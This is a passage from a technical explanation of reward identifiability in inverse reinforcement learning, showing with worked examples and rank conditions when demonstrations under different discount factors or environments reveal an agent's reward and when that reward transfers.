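In the garage example, the immediate rewards were −2.5 for replacing a worn engine, −1.2 for overhauling it and 0.9 for running it as it was. A myopic manager with the same reward would replace it 2.9 per cent of the time, overhaul it 10.6 per cent and keep running it 86.5 per cent. An observer can work out from these percentages that replacement earns 1.3 less immediate reward than an overhaul. The original, far-sighted manager's percentages show that replacement is nevertheless better by 0.5 overall. The future after a replacement must therefore be worth 1.8 more than the future after an overhaul, or 2 more before discounting. This matches the soft values of 5 and 3 in the original example.

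The myopic manager's choices alone would not be enough, because they compare actions within one state but do not show whether a worn engine is a better or worse situation than a new one. In the two-state example, a myopic agent under Reward 2 goes to B with probability 71.1 per cent from either state. The observer learns that going to B earns 0.9 more than going to A, but not that each destination earns 1 less when the agent starts at B. The observer can infer this from the far-sighted agent, whose indifference implies that 0.9d₁ equals 0.9.

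When γ₂ = 0, an observer can infer the difference in immediate reward between any two actions in any state from the myopic agent, and the difference in their total value from the far-sighted agent. Subtracting the first difference from the second leaves γ₁ times the difference in expected soft value between the states to which the two actions lead. These results determine the soft values up to a constant only if together they connect all the states, which depends on the dynamics.

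### The exact condition

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition under which policies for any two different discount factors, under the same dynamics, identify the reward up to a constant. With the actions numbered a₁ to a_k, they do so if and only if the matrices T_a₁ − T_a₂, T_a₁ − T_a₃, …, T_a₁ − T_a_k, stacked on top of one another, form a matrix of rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

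For any function f that assigns a number to each state, T_a f lists the expected value of f at the next state after action a. The stacked matrix sends f to zero when, in every state, this expectation is the same for all actions. Constant functions always have this property, so the rank can't exceed |S| − 1. The condition requires that no non-constant function has it.

To see why this is sufficient, suppose that two rewards fit both agents. Let w₁ be the difference between the first agent's soft values under the two rewards, and w₂ the same difference for the second agent. The two rewards then differ by w₁ − γ₁T_a w₁ and also by w₂ − γ₂T_a w₂. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

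w₁ − w₂ = T_a(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂), for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expectation of γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is the same for every action. By the condition, γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must then equal some constant c. Its expectation is also c, so w₁ − w₂ = c. Solving the two equations gives w₁ = c(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂), so w₁ and w₂ are both constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

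The condition is also necessary. Suppose some non-constant function w has the same expectation after every action, and call that expectation u(s). Let p₁ = w − γ₂u and p₂ = w − γ₁u. Then

p₁ − γ₁T_a p₁ = w − (γ₁ + γ₂)u + γ₁γ₂T_a u.

Swapping the two discount factors leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so p₂ − γ₂T_a p₂ has the same value. Adding this expression to the reward is therefore shaping for both agents, and neither changes its policy. The expression is not constant, because if it were, p₁ and p₂ would both be constant, and then so would u and w.

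Cao and colleagues had found the same condition in a different problem, with a single agent whose reward depends only on the state. Comparing two actions in one state then cancels the reward and leaves only differences in future value. With two discount factors, comparing the two agents cancels the reward, so it may depend on the action too.

Their work also gives a way to check the condition without computing a rank when the dynamics are deterministic. Two states are linked if some state has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second. A function whose expectation does not depend on the action must have equal values at linked states, and therefore along any chain of links. The condition holds exactly when such chains join all the states. In the two-state example, an agent at A can reach either A or B, so the two states are linked and the condition holds. The same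 check works for random dynamics if every state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

### Where two discount factors are not enough

Demonstrations under two discount factors identify the reward only if the dynamics meet a further requirement. Cao and colleagues include this requirement in their theorem, but their abstract's claim that the reward can be recovered from demonstrations under "two distinct discount factors" is too strong as a general statement. In the most extreme case, actions have no effect on the next state, so every agent chooses by immediate reward alone. All discount factors then produce the same policy, and a second one adds no information.

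A second discount factor can also fail to identify the reward in less extreme cases. For example, a courier might alternate between warehouses and shops, choosing which shop to visit next and then which warehouse. The shops are linked to one another and so are the warehouses, but no shop is linked to a warehouse. An extra reward of 5 for every visit to a shop would not change the courier's choices at any discount factor, because the courier cannot alter how often these visits occur. An observer could therefore watch a patient courier and an impatient one indefinitely without learning whether they prefer shops to warehouses.

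The failure can be harder to spot when the dynamics are random. Rolland and colleagues give an environment with three states, two actions and the following transition probabilities.

| Present state | Next-state probabilities (1, 2, 3), first action | Next-state probabilities (1, 2, 3), second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

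In every state, the choice of action affects the transition probabilities, but never the probability of landing in state 3. The expected next-state value of a function equal to 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere therefore doesn't depend on the action. The difference between the two transition matrices has rank 1, but the condition requires rank 2.

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the formula from the proof gives a change to the reward that neither agent's behaviour can reveal.

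| State | Added to the reward for the first action | Added to the reward for the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.267 | −0.276 |
| 2 | −0.1495 | −0.1315 |
| 3 | 0.4575 | 0.4755 |

The observer also cannot detect any positive or negative multiple of this change, and so cannot tell whether either agent likes being in state 3. A third discount factor would settle the question in this environment.

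The small differences between the two columns are needed because the agents can influence how soon they reach state 3. They cannot affect whether the next state is 3, but they can choose between states 1 and 2, and the probability of then moving to state 3 is 0.3 from state 1 and 0.2 from state 2. A flat bonus for state 3 would therefore give them a reason to prefer state 1. The small differences cancel that reason for both discount factors.

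### Cases where varying the discount factor works

Failures of this kind depend on exact equalities between transition probabilities, which randomly generated dynamics almost never satisfy. This explains the result of a second experiment by Cao and colleagues, which used the random environment with 10 states and 5 actions where a single policy had led their algorithm to wrong rewards. They added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to the one for 0.95 and searched for one reward that fitted both, from the same six starting points. Every search came close to the true reward, up to a constant. The remaining errors, which they attribute to the optimisation algorithm, were about a tenth as large as with one policy. Rolland and colleagues point out that Cao and colleagues did not check whether their environment met the requirement on the dynamics, and they state their own condition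 in a form that a computer can test directly.

Structured problems can also satisfy the condition, even with infinitely many states. Cao and colleagues study a one-dimensional linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, a standard model in control theory. The state and the action are real numbers. For example, the state could be a room's temperature relative to a target, and the action could be the amount of heating or cooling. The next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, whose size may also depend on them. The reward is quadratic, so it can penalise both discomfort and energy use. The regularised agent draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state.

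Because the reward is quadratic, the soft value must be quadratic too:

v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀.

This soft value has three free parameters, whereas a general one over infinitely many states has infinitely many. Since β₀ only adds a constant to the reward, the observer needs to find only β₁ and β₂.

In the simplest room, the next temperature is s + a plus noise of fixed size. In the formula for the reward, raising β₂ by 1 changes the coefficients of s², sa and a² by 1 − γ, −2γ and −γ. One agent's policy therefore confines these three coefficients to a line, along which β₂ varies. The line's direction is (0.1, −1.8, −0.9) for γ = 0.9 and (0.5, −1, −0.5) for γ = 0.5. The true coefficients lie on both lines, and because the lines are not parallel, they meet only at that point.

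Once β₂ is known, the same argument gives β₁. Raising β₁ by 1 changes the coefficient of s by 1 − γ and the coefficient of a by −γ, so each agent restricts the two coefficients to a line. The lines have directions (0.1, −0.9) for γ = 0.9 and (0.5, −0.5) for γ = 0.5, so they also cross once. The directions differ because the formula multiplies the next state's value by γ but does not discount the present state's value. Changing γ therefore changes the proportions between the coefficients, not just their overall size.

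In this setting, two different discount factors suffice if the action affects the average next state. Cao and colleagues conclude that they always suffice, but their own test for parallel lines implies this condition. If a device changed only how much the temperature fluctuated, the expected next temperature would be the same whatever the agent did, and the lines for β₁ would be parallel at every discount factor. When the action shifts the average, the expectation of any non-constant quadratic function of the next state depends on the action, so the requirement that Rolland and colleagues found for finite environments holds here too.

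## What a second environment reveals

A second agent with the same reward and discount factor can also help identify the reward if its environment has different dynamics. The gains and losses in a shaping term cancel only under the dynamics used to construct the term.

Let T1_a and T2_a be the transition matrices for action a in the first and second environments. Take a shaping term built for the first environment from a potential Φ, and subtract the term that the same potential gives in the second. The remainder is

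(γ₁T1_a − γ₂T2_a)Φ,

and only this part of the original term can affect the second agent. If both agents have the same discount factor γ, the remainder is γ times the difference between the potential that the action leads to, on average, in the first environment and in the second.

### The two-state example with unreliable actions

Suppose that a second agent faces the earlier choice between states A and B, also with γ = 0.9, but every action has the opposite effect 20 per cent of the time. When this happens, an agent that chose to stay moves to the other state, and one that chose to move stays where it is. The reward depends on the action chosen, so under Reward 2 an agent at A earns 0.9 for choosing to move even if it doesn't reach B.

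Under Reward 1, which is zero everywhere, the second agent still chooses evenly. Reward 2 contains a shaping term with potential 1 at B and 0 at A. Aiming at B reaches B with certainty in the first environment and with probability 0.8 in the second, which leaves 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. Aiming at A never reaches B in the first environment but does so with probability 0.2 in the second, which leaves 0.9 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.18. The agent has the same two options in both states, so once the harmless part of the reward is set aside, A and B have the same soft value. The options therefore differ by 0.36, and the agent aims at B with probability

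e^0.36/(1 + e^0.36) = 1.433/2.433 ≈ 0.589.

The same calculation works for other rates of failure.

| How often an action has the opposite effect | Advantage of aiming at B | Probability of aiming at B under Reward 1 | Probability of aiming at B under Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 50% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 50% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 50% | 71.1% |
| Always | 1.80 | 50% | 85.8% |

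At 50 per cent, the agent's choice has no effect on where it goes, so it compares only immediate rewards and behaves exactly like the myopic agent with γ = 0, which also went to B 71.1 per cent of the time.

### One reward written twice

To work backwards from the two policies, the observer writes the unknown reward once in terms of each agent. Both expressions must give the same number for every state and action:

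λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' T1(s'|s,a) v₁(s') = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s' T2(s'|s,a) v₂(s').

Moving the known policies to the right gives

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' T1(s'|s,a) v₁(s') − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ_s' T2(s'|s,a) v₂(s') = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

The reward cancels, leaving only the two agents' soft values as unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A||S| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The observer can solve these equations for the soft values, then compute the reward by putting either agent's values into the reward formula.

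If a linear system has a solution, any other solution differs from it by something that satisfies the same equations with zeros on the right. Cao and colleagues base their condition on these differences. They call two sources value-distinguishing if the statement

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' T1(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s' T2(s'|s,a) w₂(s'), for every s and a,

implies that at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. The other must then be constant too. If w₁ equals c everywhere, the left-hand side is (1 − γ₁)c, and the only w₂ that matches it is the constant (1 − γ₁)c/(1 − γ₂).

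Up to sign, the left side of the statement is a shaping term for the first source and the right side is a shaping term for the second. Only shaping leaves a regularised agent's policy unchanged, so two sources are value-distinguishing when adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as shaping for both sources.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two sources are value-distinguishing, either no reward fits both policies or the policies identify the reward up to a constant. Suppose the equations have two solutions. The differences between them satisfy the statement above, so these differences are constant, and the resulting rewards differ only by a constant. If the equations have no solution, no reward fits both policies.

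### When no common reward exists

As with two discount factors, the observer can test the assumption that the agents share a reward by checking whether the equations have a solution. At most 2|S| − 1 of the |A||S| equations can be independent, so at least |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 are left over, and these hold only if the two policies are consistent with a shared reward. With 10 states and 5 actions there are at least 31 of these checks, while the two-state example has one.

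Two agents can pass the checks even if they have different rewards. If the first agent in the example pursues Reward 1 and the second pursues Reward 2, all the equations still hold, because the first agent chooses evenly under either reward. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the first agent also pursues Reward 2.

The assumption is easier to defend when both sets of demonstrations come from the same agent. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent in an environment that changes over time, as long as the agent adapts and its reward stays the same. In the garage example, the two sets would be the manager's decisions before and after the purchase of more reliable engines.

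### A test that a computer can run

Value-distinguishing is defined over all pairs of functions, so it is hard to check directly. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition on a single matrix. For each action a, they place the blocks I − γ₁T1_a and I − γ₂T2_a side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The resulting matrix has |A||S| rows and 2|S| columns. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it has 2|S| − 1 linearly independent rows.

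The rank can never be 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward raises both agents' values by amounts that cancel in every equation.

If the rank is 2|S| − 1, this is the only direction in which the values can change and still satisfy every equation, so every reward that fits both policies differs from the true one by a constant. If the rank is lower, there is another direction in which w₁ or w₂ is not constant, and by the earlier argument neither can then be constant. The corresponding change to the reward, w₁ − γ₁T1_a w₁, leaves both policies unchanged. This change cannot be a constant k, because w₁ would then equal k/(1 − γ₁) in every state. The rank condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant.

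If the two sources are identical, the matrix has rank |S|, because the second set of columns repeats the first. The rank also can't exceed |S| when there is only one action, as expected, since an agent without a choice reveals nothing about its preferences. When only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to the earlier one on differences between transition matrices.

A third source adds |S| unknown values and another |A||S| equations. It is enough to compare the first source with the second and the first with the third, because those comparisons imply the one between the second and third. The matrix for action a then has two rows of blocks:

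I − γ₁T1_a, I − γ₂T2_a, 0

I − γ₁T1_a, 0, I − γ₃T3_a

With three sources, the matrix stacked over all actions must have rank 3|S| − 1. In the three-state environment where the agents could not affect the probability of landing in state 3, two discount factors give rank 4, but the test for two sources requires 5. Rolland and colleagues' figures for three different discount factors imply rank 8, which meets the requirement for three sources.

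### Recovering the reward step by step

Rolland and colleagues also describe how to compute the reward, but their pseudocode contains two slips. It inverts a rank-deficient matrix, which has no inverse, and it reverses the signs of the value terms in the reward. The corrected procedure is as follows.

1. Obtain both agents' policies and dynamics, by counting if necessary, along with γ₁, γ₂ and λ.
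2. Build a matrix with one row for each state and action. Put the matching row of I − γ₁T1_a in the first |S| columns and the matching row of −(I − γ₂T2_a) in the rest.
3. Compute the rank. If it is below 2|S| − 1, stop, because the two sources cannot identify the reward.
4. For each row, compute the right-hand side, λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).
5. Set v₁ to zero in one state, delete that column, and solve for the other 2|S| − 1 values by least squares. If the equations do not all hold, no reward fits both agents exactly.
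6. Compute the reward as r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' T1(s'|s,a) v₁(s').

When the policies are estimated, the equations in step 5 will never hold exactly, and how much the errors distort the reward depends on the matrix. An observer who has to stop at step 3 can still use a rule to choose one reward from the family, but the rule does not show which reward is the true one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to make this choice for a single environment.

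In the two-state example, the first agent chooses each action with equal probability, and the second aims at B with probability 0.589. Steps 2 and 4 give four equations.

| State and action | Equation |
|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1v₁(A) − 0.28v₂(A) + 0.18v₂(B) = −0.196 |
| A, move | v₁(A) − 0.9v₁(B) − 0.82v₂(A) + 0.72v₂(B) = 0.164 |
| B, stay | 0.1v₁(B) + 0.18v₂(A) − 0.28v₂(B) = 0.164 |
| B, move | −0.9v₁(A) + v₁(B) + 0.72v₂(A) − 0.82v₂(B) = −0.196 |

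Adding the first and third equations and subtracting the second gives the fourth, so the rank is at most 3. The first three are independent, because the only combination of the first and third that matches the second's coefficients of v₁ is ten times the first minus nine times the third, and this gives v₂(A) a coefficient of −4.42 instead of −0.82. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the two sources identify the reward.

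As before, let d₁ = v₁(A) − v₁(B) and d₂ = v₂(A) − v₂(B). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.9d₁ − 0.54d₂ = 0.36, and subtracting the fourth from the first gives d₁ − d₂ = 0. Both gaps are therefore 1, as they were with two discount factors. Step 6 then gives the same answer, Reward 2 with every entry lowered by 0.593.

We can check the arithmetic with the second agent's values, v₂(A) = 1.161 and v₂(B) = 0.161. They give a reward for staying at A of log 0.411 + 1.161 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.161 + 0.2 × 0.161), which is also −0.593.

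### Random dynamics and a gridworld

Rolland and colleagues first tried the test on randomly generated dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions. The matrix has 90 rows and 36 columns, so the required rank is 35. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and found a rank of 35 every time. The reward they recovered matched the true one up to a constant.

Random dynamics almost never produce the exact equalities that make such a test fail. Real environments often do, because their transition matrices contain many zeros and repeated values, so a structured environment is a harder test.

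The experiment uses a gridworld, a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent can go up, down, left or right. An action that would take the agent off the grid leaves it where it is. Each action works as intended with probability 1 − α, and with probability α the agent moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell. The reward depends on both the state and the action, combining a value for each cell with a penalty of 30 for going right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up.

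One agent acted with noise level α = 0.4 and the other with α = 0.2, both with γ = 0.9. The two sources passed the rank test, which requires a rank of 199 here, and the procedure recovered the reward up to a constant. It did so again in a second version, where the agents had the same noise level but different discount factors.

A short calculation explains why both versions succeed. Let D_a be the matrix of intended moves for action a, and N the matrix of random moves, which is the same for every action. The transition matrices are then (1 − α₁)D_a + α₁N and (1 − α₂)D_a + α₂N. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ satisfy the statement in the definition of value-distinguishing, and let f = (1 − α₁)w₁ − (1 − α₂)w₂. The statement becomes

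w₁ − w₂ = γD_a f + γN(w₁ − w₂ − f).

Only D_a f could depend on the action, so it must be the same for all four actions. This means that f has equal values at any two cells the agent can reach from the same cell by different actions. Chains of such pairs join all the cells in this grid, so f is constant. The two terms in f then cancel and leave w₁ − w₂ = γN(w₁ − w₂). Since N takes averages and γ is less than 1, w₁ and w₂ must be equal. Then f = (α₂ − α₁)w₁, and because f is constant and the noise levels differ, w₁ is constant too.

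Two noise levels are sufficient because of the same links that make two discount factors sufficient, and in this grid those links depend on the walls. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, cells that touch diagonally have the same colour. They also share a neighbour from which the agent can reach either, so all the cells of one colour are linked. A wall links the two colours, because an agent beside it can stay put by pushing against it or step to a cell of the other colour. If each edge of the grid instead connected to the opposite edge, every action would move the agent to a cell of the other colour. As with the courier who alternates between warehouses and shops, neither a second noise level nor a second discount factor would then reveal whether the agent preferred black cells to white ones.

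### Which differences between environments help

Noise was useful in the gridworld because it sometimes overrode the agent's choice, but noise that is only added to the result may reveal nothing. In the heating example, the next temperature was s + a plus random variation of fixed size, and the reward was quadratic. Suppose a second room is draughtier, so the variation is larger. For a quadratic soft value, this changes the expected future value by the same amount for every action. The agent therefore behaves exactly as it did in the first room, so the observer learns nothing new.

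A room with a weaker heater, where the next temperature is s + 0.5a plus noise, is more informative. The coefficients of s², sa and a² again lie on a line, but its direction at γ = 0.9 is (0.1, −0.9, −0.225) instead of (0.1, −1.8, −0.9). The lines for the coefficients of s and a have directions (0.1, −0.45) and (0.1, −0.9). Neither pair of lines is parallel, so the two rooms identify the quadratic reward up to a constant, by Cao and colleagues' theorem for this setting.

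A second environment can help even if the agent has no control over it. For example, at a garage where a dispatcher sends buses from a large fleet, the condition of the next engine doesn't depend on what the manager did to the last one. A manager there with the same reward would make the same choices as the myopic manager, however patient they were. Those choices, combined with the decisions of a manager at an ordinary garage, identify the reward whenever a myopic manager's choices would.

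### Choosing environments for a faultless agent

The idea of using several environments is older than these results. Amin and Singh studied an agent that always takes the best action and whose reward depends only on the state. They let the observer choose which environments to present to the agent.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a cell y that lies on the way. Observing the agent after walls are added to the maze can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to y when the new walls put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

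If the observer can impose any dynamics, a simple procedure finds the whole reward. The observer first identifies the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each experiment. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0 and the present state 0.7. The agent will stay when the gamble offers the best state with probability 0.5, but will gamble when the probability is 0.75. The observer learns from this that the present state's value lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and each further experiment halves the interval. The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments needed to reach an accuracy of ε with d states is proportional to log(d/ε).

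An observer limited to a fixed list of environments can pick the one that rules out the most remaining rewards in the worst case. Amin and Singh prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many variants of Ng and Russell's method they tried misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5.

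A faultless agent's choices don't show how much better one action is than another, so greater accuracy in these results requires more environments. Under the two-source theorem, two environments can be enough for a regularised agent. Amin and Singh also recover the reward only up to a constant and a positive scale factor, while the known temperature fixes the scale for a regularised agent.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) fixes the reward's units for an optimal agent in another way. It assumes that a person has the same unknown reward in every task, such as one for driving courteously, and that each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. In its procedure, the dynamics stay the same and only the known reward changes. From every state, the person can either stay or go to a reference state worth zero. If the person stays when the known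 reward is −0.4 but leaves when it is −0.5, the unknown reward is between 0.4 and 0.5. Because the known rewards have known units, only an additive constant remains ambiguous. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the reward to within ε grows with log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states.

Amin and colleagues also considered a learner that cannot choose its tasks and receives a demonstration only after a significant mistake. The learner keeps a set of possible rewards, acts on the one at its centre, and cuts the set through the centre after each demonstration. It makes at most order d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no method can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε). The learner may still not find the reward, because if the same task keeps coming back, it can copy the first demonstration, make no more mistakes and learn nothing further.

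Changing only the known reward works because the unknown reward depends on the state alone. If it could also depend on the action, a shaping term built for the fixed dynamics would leave the person's choices unchanged no matter what known reward the observer added. The observer would then have to change the dynamics or the discount factor to detect that term.

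## When two sources fail, and when the reward still transfers

No discount factor could reveal the preference of the courier who alternated between warehouses and shops, but an environment with different routes could have. Other preferences stay hidden in every environment because they concern something the agent cannot influence.

### Variables that no action affects

An exogenous variable is a part of the state that the agent's actions never affect. Rolland and colleagues give the weather, customer demand and stock prices as examples. The agent may still respond to such a variable constantly, as a shopkeeper does by ordering more stock when demand is high. In trading, according to *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026), most of the effort has to go into learning how the exogenous part behaves.

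Suppose that the two-state example with A and B also has weather, which is either sunny or rainy and stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.75. The agent has Reward 2, as before, plus a bonus of 1 for every step that it spends in sunshine. With γ = 0.9, the bonus adds an amount W to the soft value, where

W(sun) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.75 W(sun) + 0.25 W(rain)),

W(rain) = 0.9 × (0.25 W(sun) + 0.75 W(rain)).

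The solution is W(sun) = 5.91 and W(rain) = 4.09. Whether an agent at A in sunshine stays or moves, the probability of sunshine at the next step is 0.75. The bonus therefore adds 1 now and 4.91 in discounted future value to both actions, and the agent still chooses evenly. The same happens to every other agent in the example.

| Second agent | Added value in sunshine | Added value in rain | Probability of aiming at B, with or without the bonus |
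|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 5.91 | 4.09 | 50% |
| γ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 59.9% |
| Actions have the opposite effect 20% of the time | 5.91 | 4.09 | 58.9% |
| Sunshine lasts with probability 0.5, rain with 0.9 | 2.97 | 1.41 | 50% |

The size of the bonus doesn't matter. An observer could watch all four agents forever without learning whether their reward for sunshine is positive, negative or zero.

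Rolland and colleagues prove in general that if some variable's next value depends only on its own present value, no number of sources identifies the reward, even up to a constant. This holds even if the variable affects everything else, as when rain makes the agent slip, and even if it behaves differently from one source to the next.

A bonus b that depends only on the exogenous variable counts as shaping in every source. Let P_i be the matrix of the variable's transition probabilities in source i. The equation W_i = b + γ_i P_i W_i has a solution because γ_i is less than 1. Since actions don't affect the variable, the expected next value of W_i is P_i W_i whatever the agent does, so b equals W_i − γ_i T_a W_i for every action a. This is a shaping term with potential −W_i. A variable with m possible values therefore leaves at least m − 1 numbers free, in addition to the usual constant.

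Designers of learning algorithms use the same fact. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) consider rewards that are the sum of an exogenous part and a part that the agent can influence. They prove that an agent can ignore the exogenous part and still find an optimal policy. This is convenient for the agent, but it means that an observer cannot infer the exogenous part from the agent's behaviour.

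Behaviour can still reveal how the weather interacts with things the agent controls. If sunshine is worth 1 more to the agent at B than at A, suitable sources will show this, because the agent chooses where to be when the sun is likely to shine. But the sources won't show whether the agent enjoys sunshine at B or dislikes it at A, because those two rewards differ only by a bonus for sunshine everywhere.

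### When the hidden preference matters

An observer who gets the bonus wrong will still predict the agent's behaviour correctly as long as the agent cannot influence the weather. The error matters once an agent gains some influence over it.

In a new environment, again with γ = 0.9, going to B always brings sunshine at the next step and going to A always brings rain. Reward 2 on its own still gives the agent no reason to prefer either destination. With the bonus of 1 for sunshine, going to B is worth 0.9 more than going to A, and the agent goes to B 71.1 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 1 for sunshine instead, it goes to B 28.9 per cent of the time. All the earlier demonstrations are consistent with both predictions.

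Demonstrations from this new environment would resolve the ambiguity in the reward, since the weather is no longer exogenous there. The result of Rolland and colleagues holds for any number of sources, but only if the variable is exogenous in all of them. But for the weather or the stock market, it may be impossible to find a source where the agent has any influence.

### States that no agent reaches

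If a garage has only ever run diesel buses, even a long record of its work doesn't show how its manager would treat an electric one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for an entropy-regularised agent, this limitation adds only the rewards for unreachable transitions to the ambiguities already described.

An optimal agent may also avoid some states it could reach. The observer then learns only that the reward there is too low to attract it.

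A second source helps with a state the first agent can't reach only if the second agent can reach it. Even then, each equation comparing the two agents uses both policies at the same state, so a state that only one agent reaches supplies no equation of its own.

### Transfer without identification

An observer often wants to predict behaviour in one new environment, which can be possible even when the reward is ambiguous. If all the rewards that fit sources 1 and 2 lead to the same policy in environment 3, the observer can use any of them to predict behaviour there.

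Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition. Let M₁₂ be the matrix from the two-source rank test and M₁₂₃ the one from the three-source test, with environment 3 as the third source. Every reward that fits sources 1 and 2 is optimal in environment 3, meaning that it yields the policy that the true reward would yield there, if and only if

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|.

The number of columns minus the rank is the number of independent changes in soft values that leave the equations satisfied. M₁₂ has 2|S| columns and M₁₂₃ has 3|S|, so the condition requires this number to be the same for both matrices. Any change to the reward that leaves the first two agents' behaviour unchanged must then be a shaping term in environment 3 as well. A reward therefore transfers to environment 3 exactly when demonstrations from there would give the observer no further information about it.

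The proof relies on the matrix I − γ₃T3_a being invertible, which means that at most one potential in environment 3 can produce a given change to the reward. Demonstrations from the third agent can therefore only rule out undetectable changes, and the two counts are equal when no changes are ruled out. If the counts differ, some reward fits both sources but leads to a suboptimal policy in environment 3.

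The weather example has four states, one for each combination of place and weather. With two agents whose discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, M₁₂ has rank 6, but identification requires rank 7. The observer cannot detect a constant added to the reward or a bonus for sunshine. For any third environment in which the weather is still exogenous, M₁₂₃ has rank 10, and 10 − 4 = 6, which equals the rank of M₁₂, so the reward transfers. For the environment where going to B brings sunshine, M₁₂₃ has rank 11, and 11 − 4 = 7, so the reward does not transfer.

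Transfer to a range of environments is much harder. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that may also face safety limits, such as a cap on the time spent in dangerous states. They prove that a reward transfers exactly to all dynamics close to the source's, and to any limits, only if the demonstrations identify it up to a constant. This holds however narrowly one defines "close". In the weather example, any such range includes dynamics in which the agent's actions shift the weather very slightly.

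These results also assume that the reward has the form r(s,a). Skalse and Abate show that if the reward can also depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained in another. In the garage, the rewards for a breakdown and a safe arrival can be chosen to average 0.9 with the old engines and any number with the better ones.

With a single source, transfer works only if the new environment has exactly the same shaping terms as the old one. The draughtier room in the heating example meets this requirement for quadratic rewards, which is also why the observer learned nothing from it. When the requirement isn't met, the observer has to choose among the rewards that fit, and the resulting prediction depends on that choice. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the reward to be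 transferred as defined only once the observer has fixed a normalisation, such as the average reward of some reference policy in each state.

### A third discount factor

Suppose an observer has watched two agents with different discount factors in one environment and wants to predict a third agent with yet another discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is possible if some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. This means that taking that action and then any other leads to the same distribution over states as taking them in the opposite order.

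An action that leaves the state exactly as it is always commutes with the rest, and it makes the argument short. Consider a change to the reward that neither agent's behaviour reveals, and let d(s) be the change for staying in state s. The change is a shaping term for both agents, built from some w₁ for the first and w₂ for the second. For the staying action, these terms are (1 − γ₁)w₁ and (1 − γ₂)w₂, and both must equal d. Substituting w₁ = d/(1 − γ₁) and w₂ = d/(1 − γ₂) into the equations for any other action gives

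T_a d = d.

Whichever action the agent takes, the expected value of d at the next state equals its value at the current one. The hidden change adds d(s) to the reward for every action in state s. This change is therefore also a shaping term at any third discount factor γ₃, built from d/(1 − γ₃). If the agent can reach every state from every other, d must be constant, and the two agents identify the reward up to a constant.

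Without a commuting action, the prediction can fail. The earlier three-state environment does not meet the transfer condition, because its rank is 4 for two discount factors and 8 for three, and 8 − 3 is 5, not 4. The change to the reward that agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 could not reveal favoured the second action in state 3 by 0.018. Suppose that the true reward is zero everywhere and the observer mistakenly adds 100 times that change. The observer would still correctly predict that both observed agents choose evenly, but would predict that a myopic agent takes the second action in state 3 about 86 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

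Commutation is sufficient but not necessary for the reward to transfer. Moves on a grid don't quite commute because walls interfere, but Rolland and colleagues found that in a gridworld with wind, a reward recovered from two discount factors gave the correct policy at a third.

### Wind and investment

That gridworld has 100 cells and four wind directions, which makes 400 states. The wind pushes the agent one extra cell in its direction, and the environment draws a new direction at random at every step, whatever the agent does. Rolland and colleagues observed agents under different probabilities for the four wind directions.

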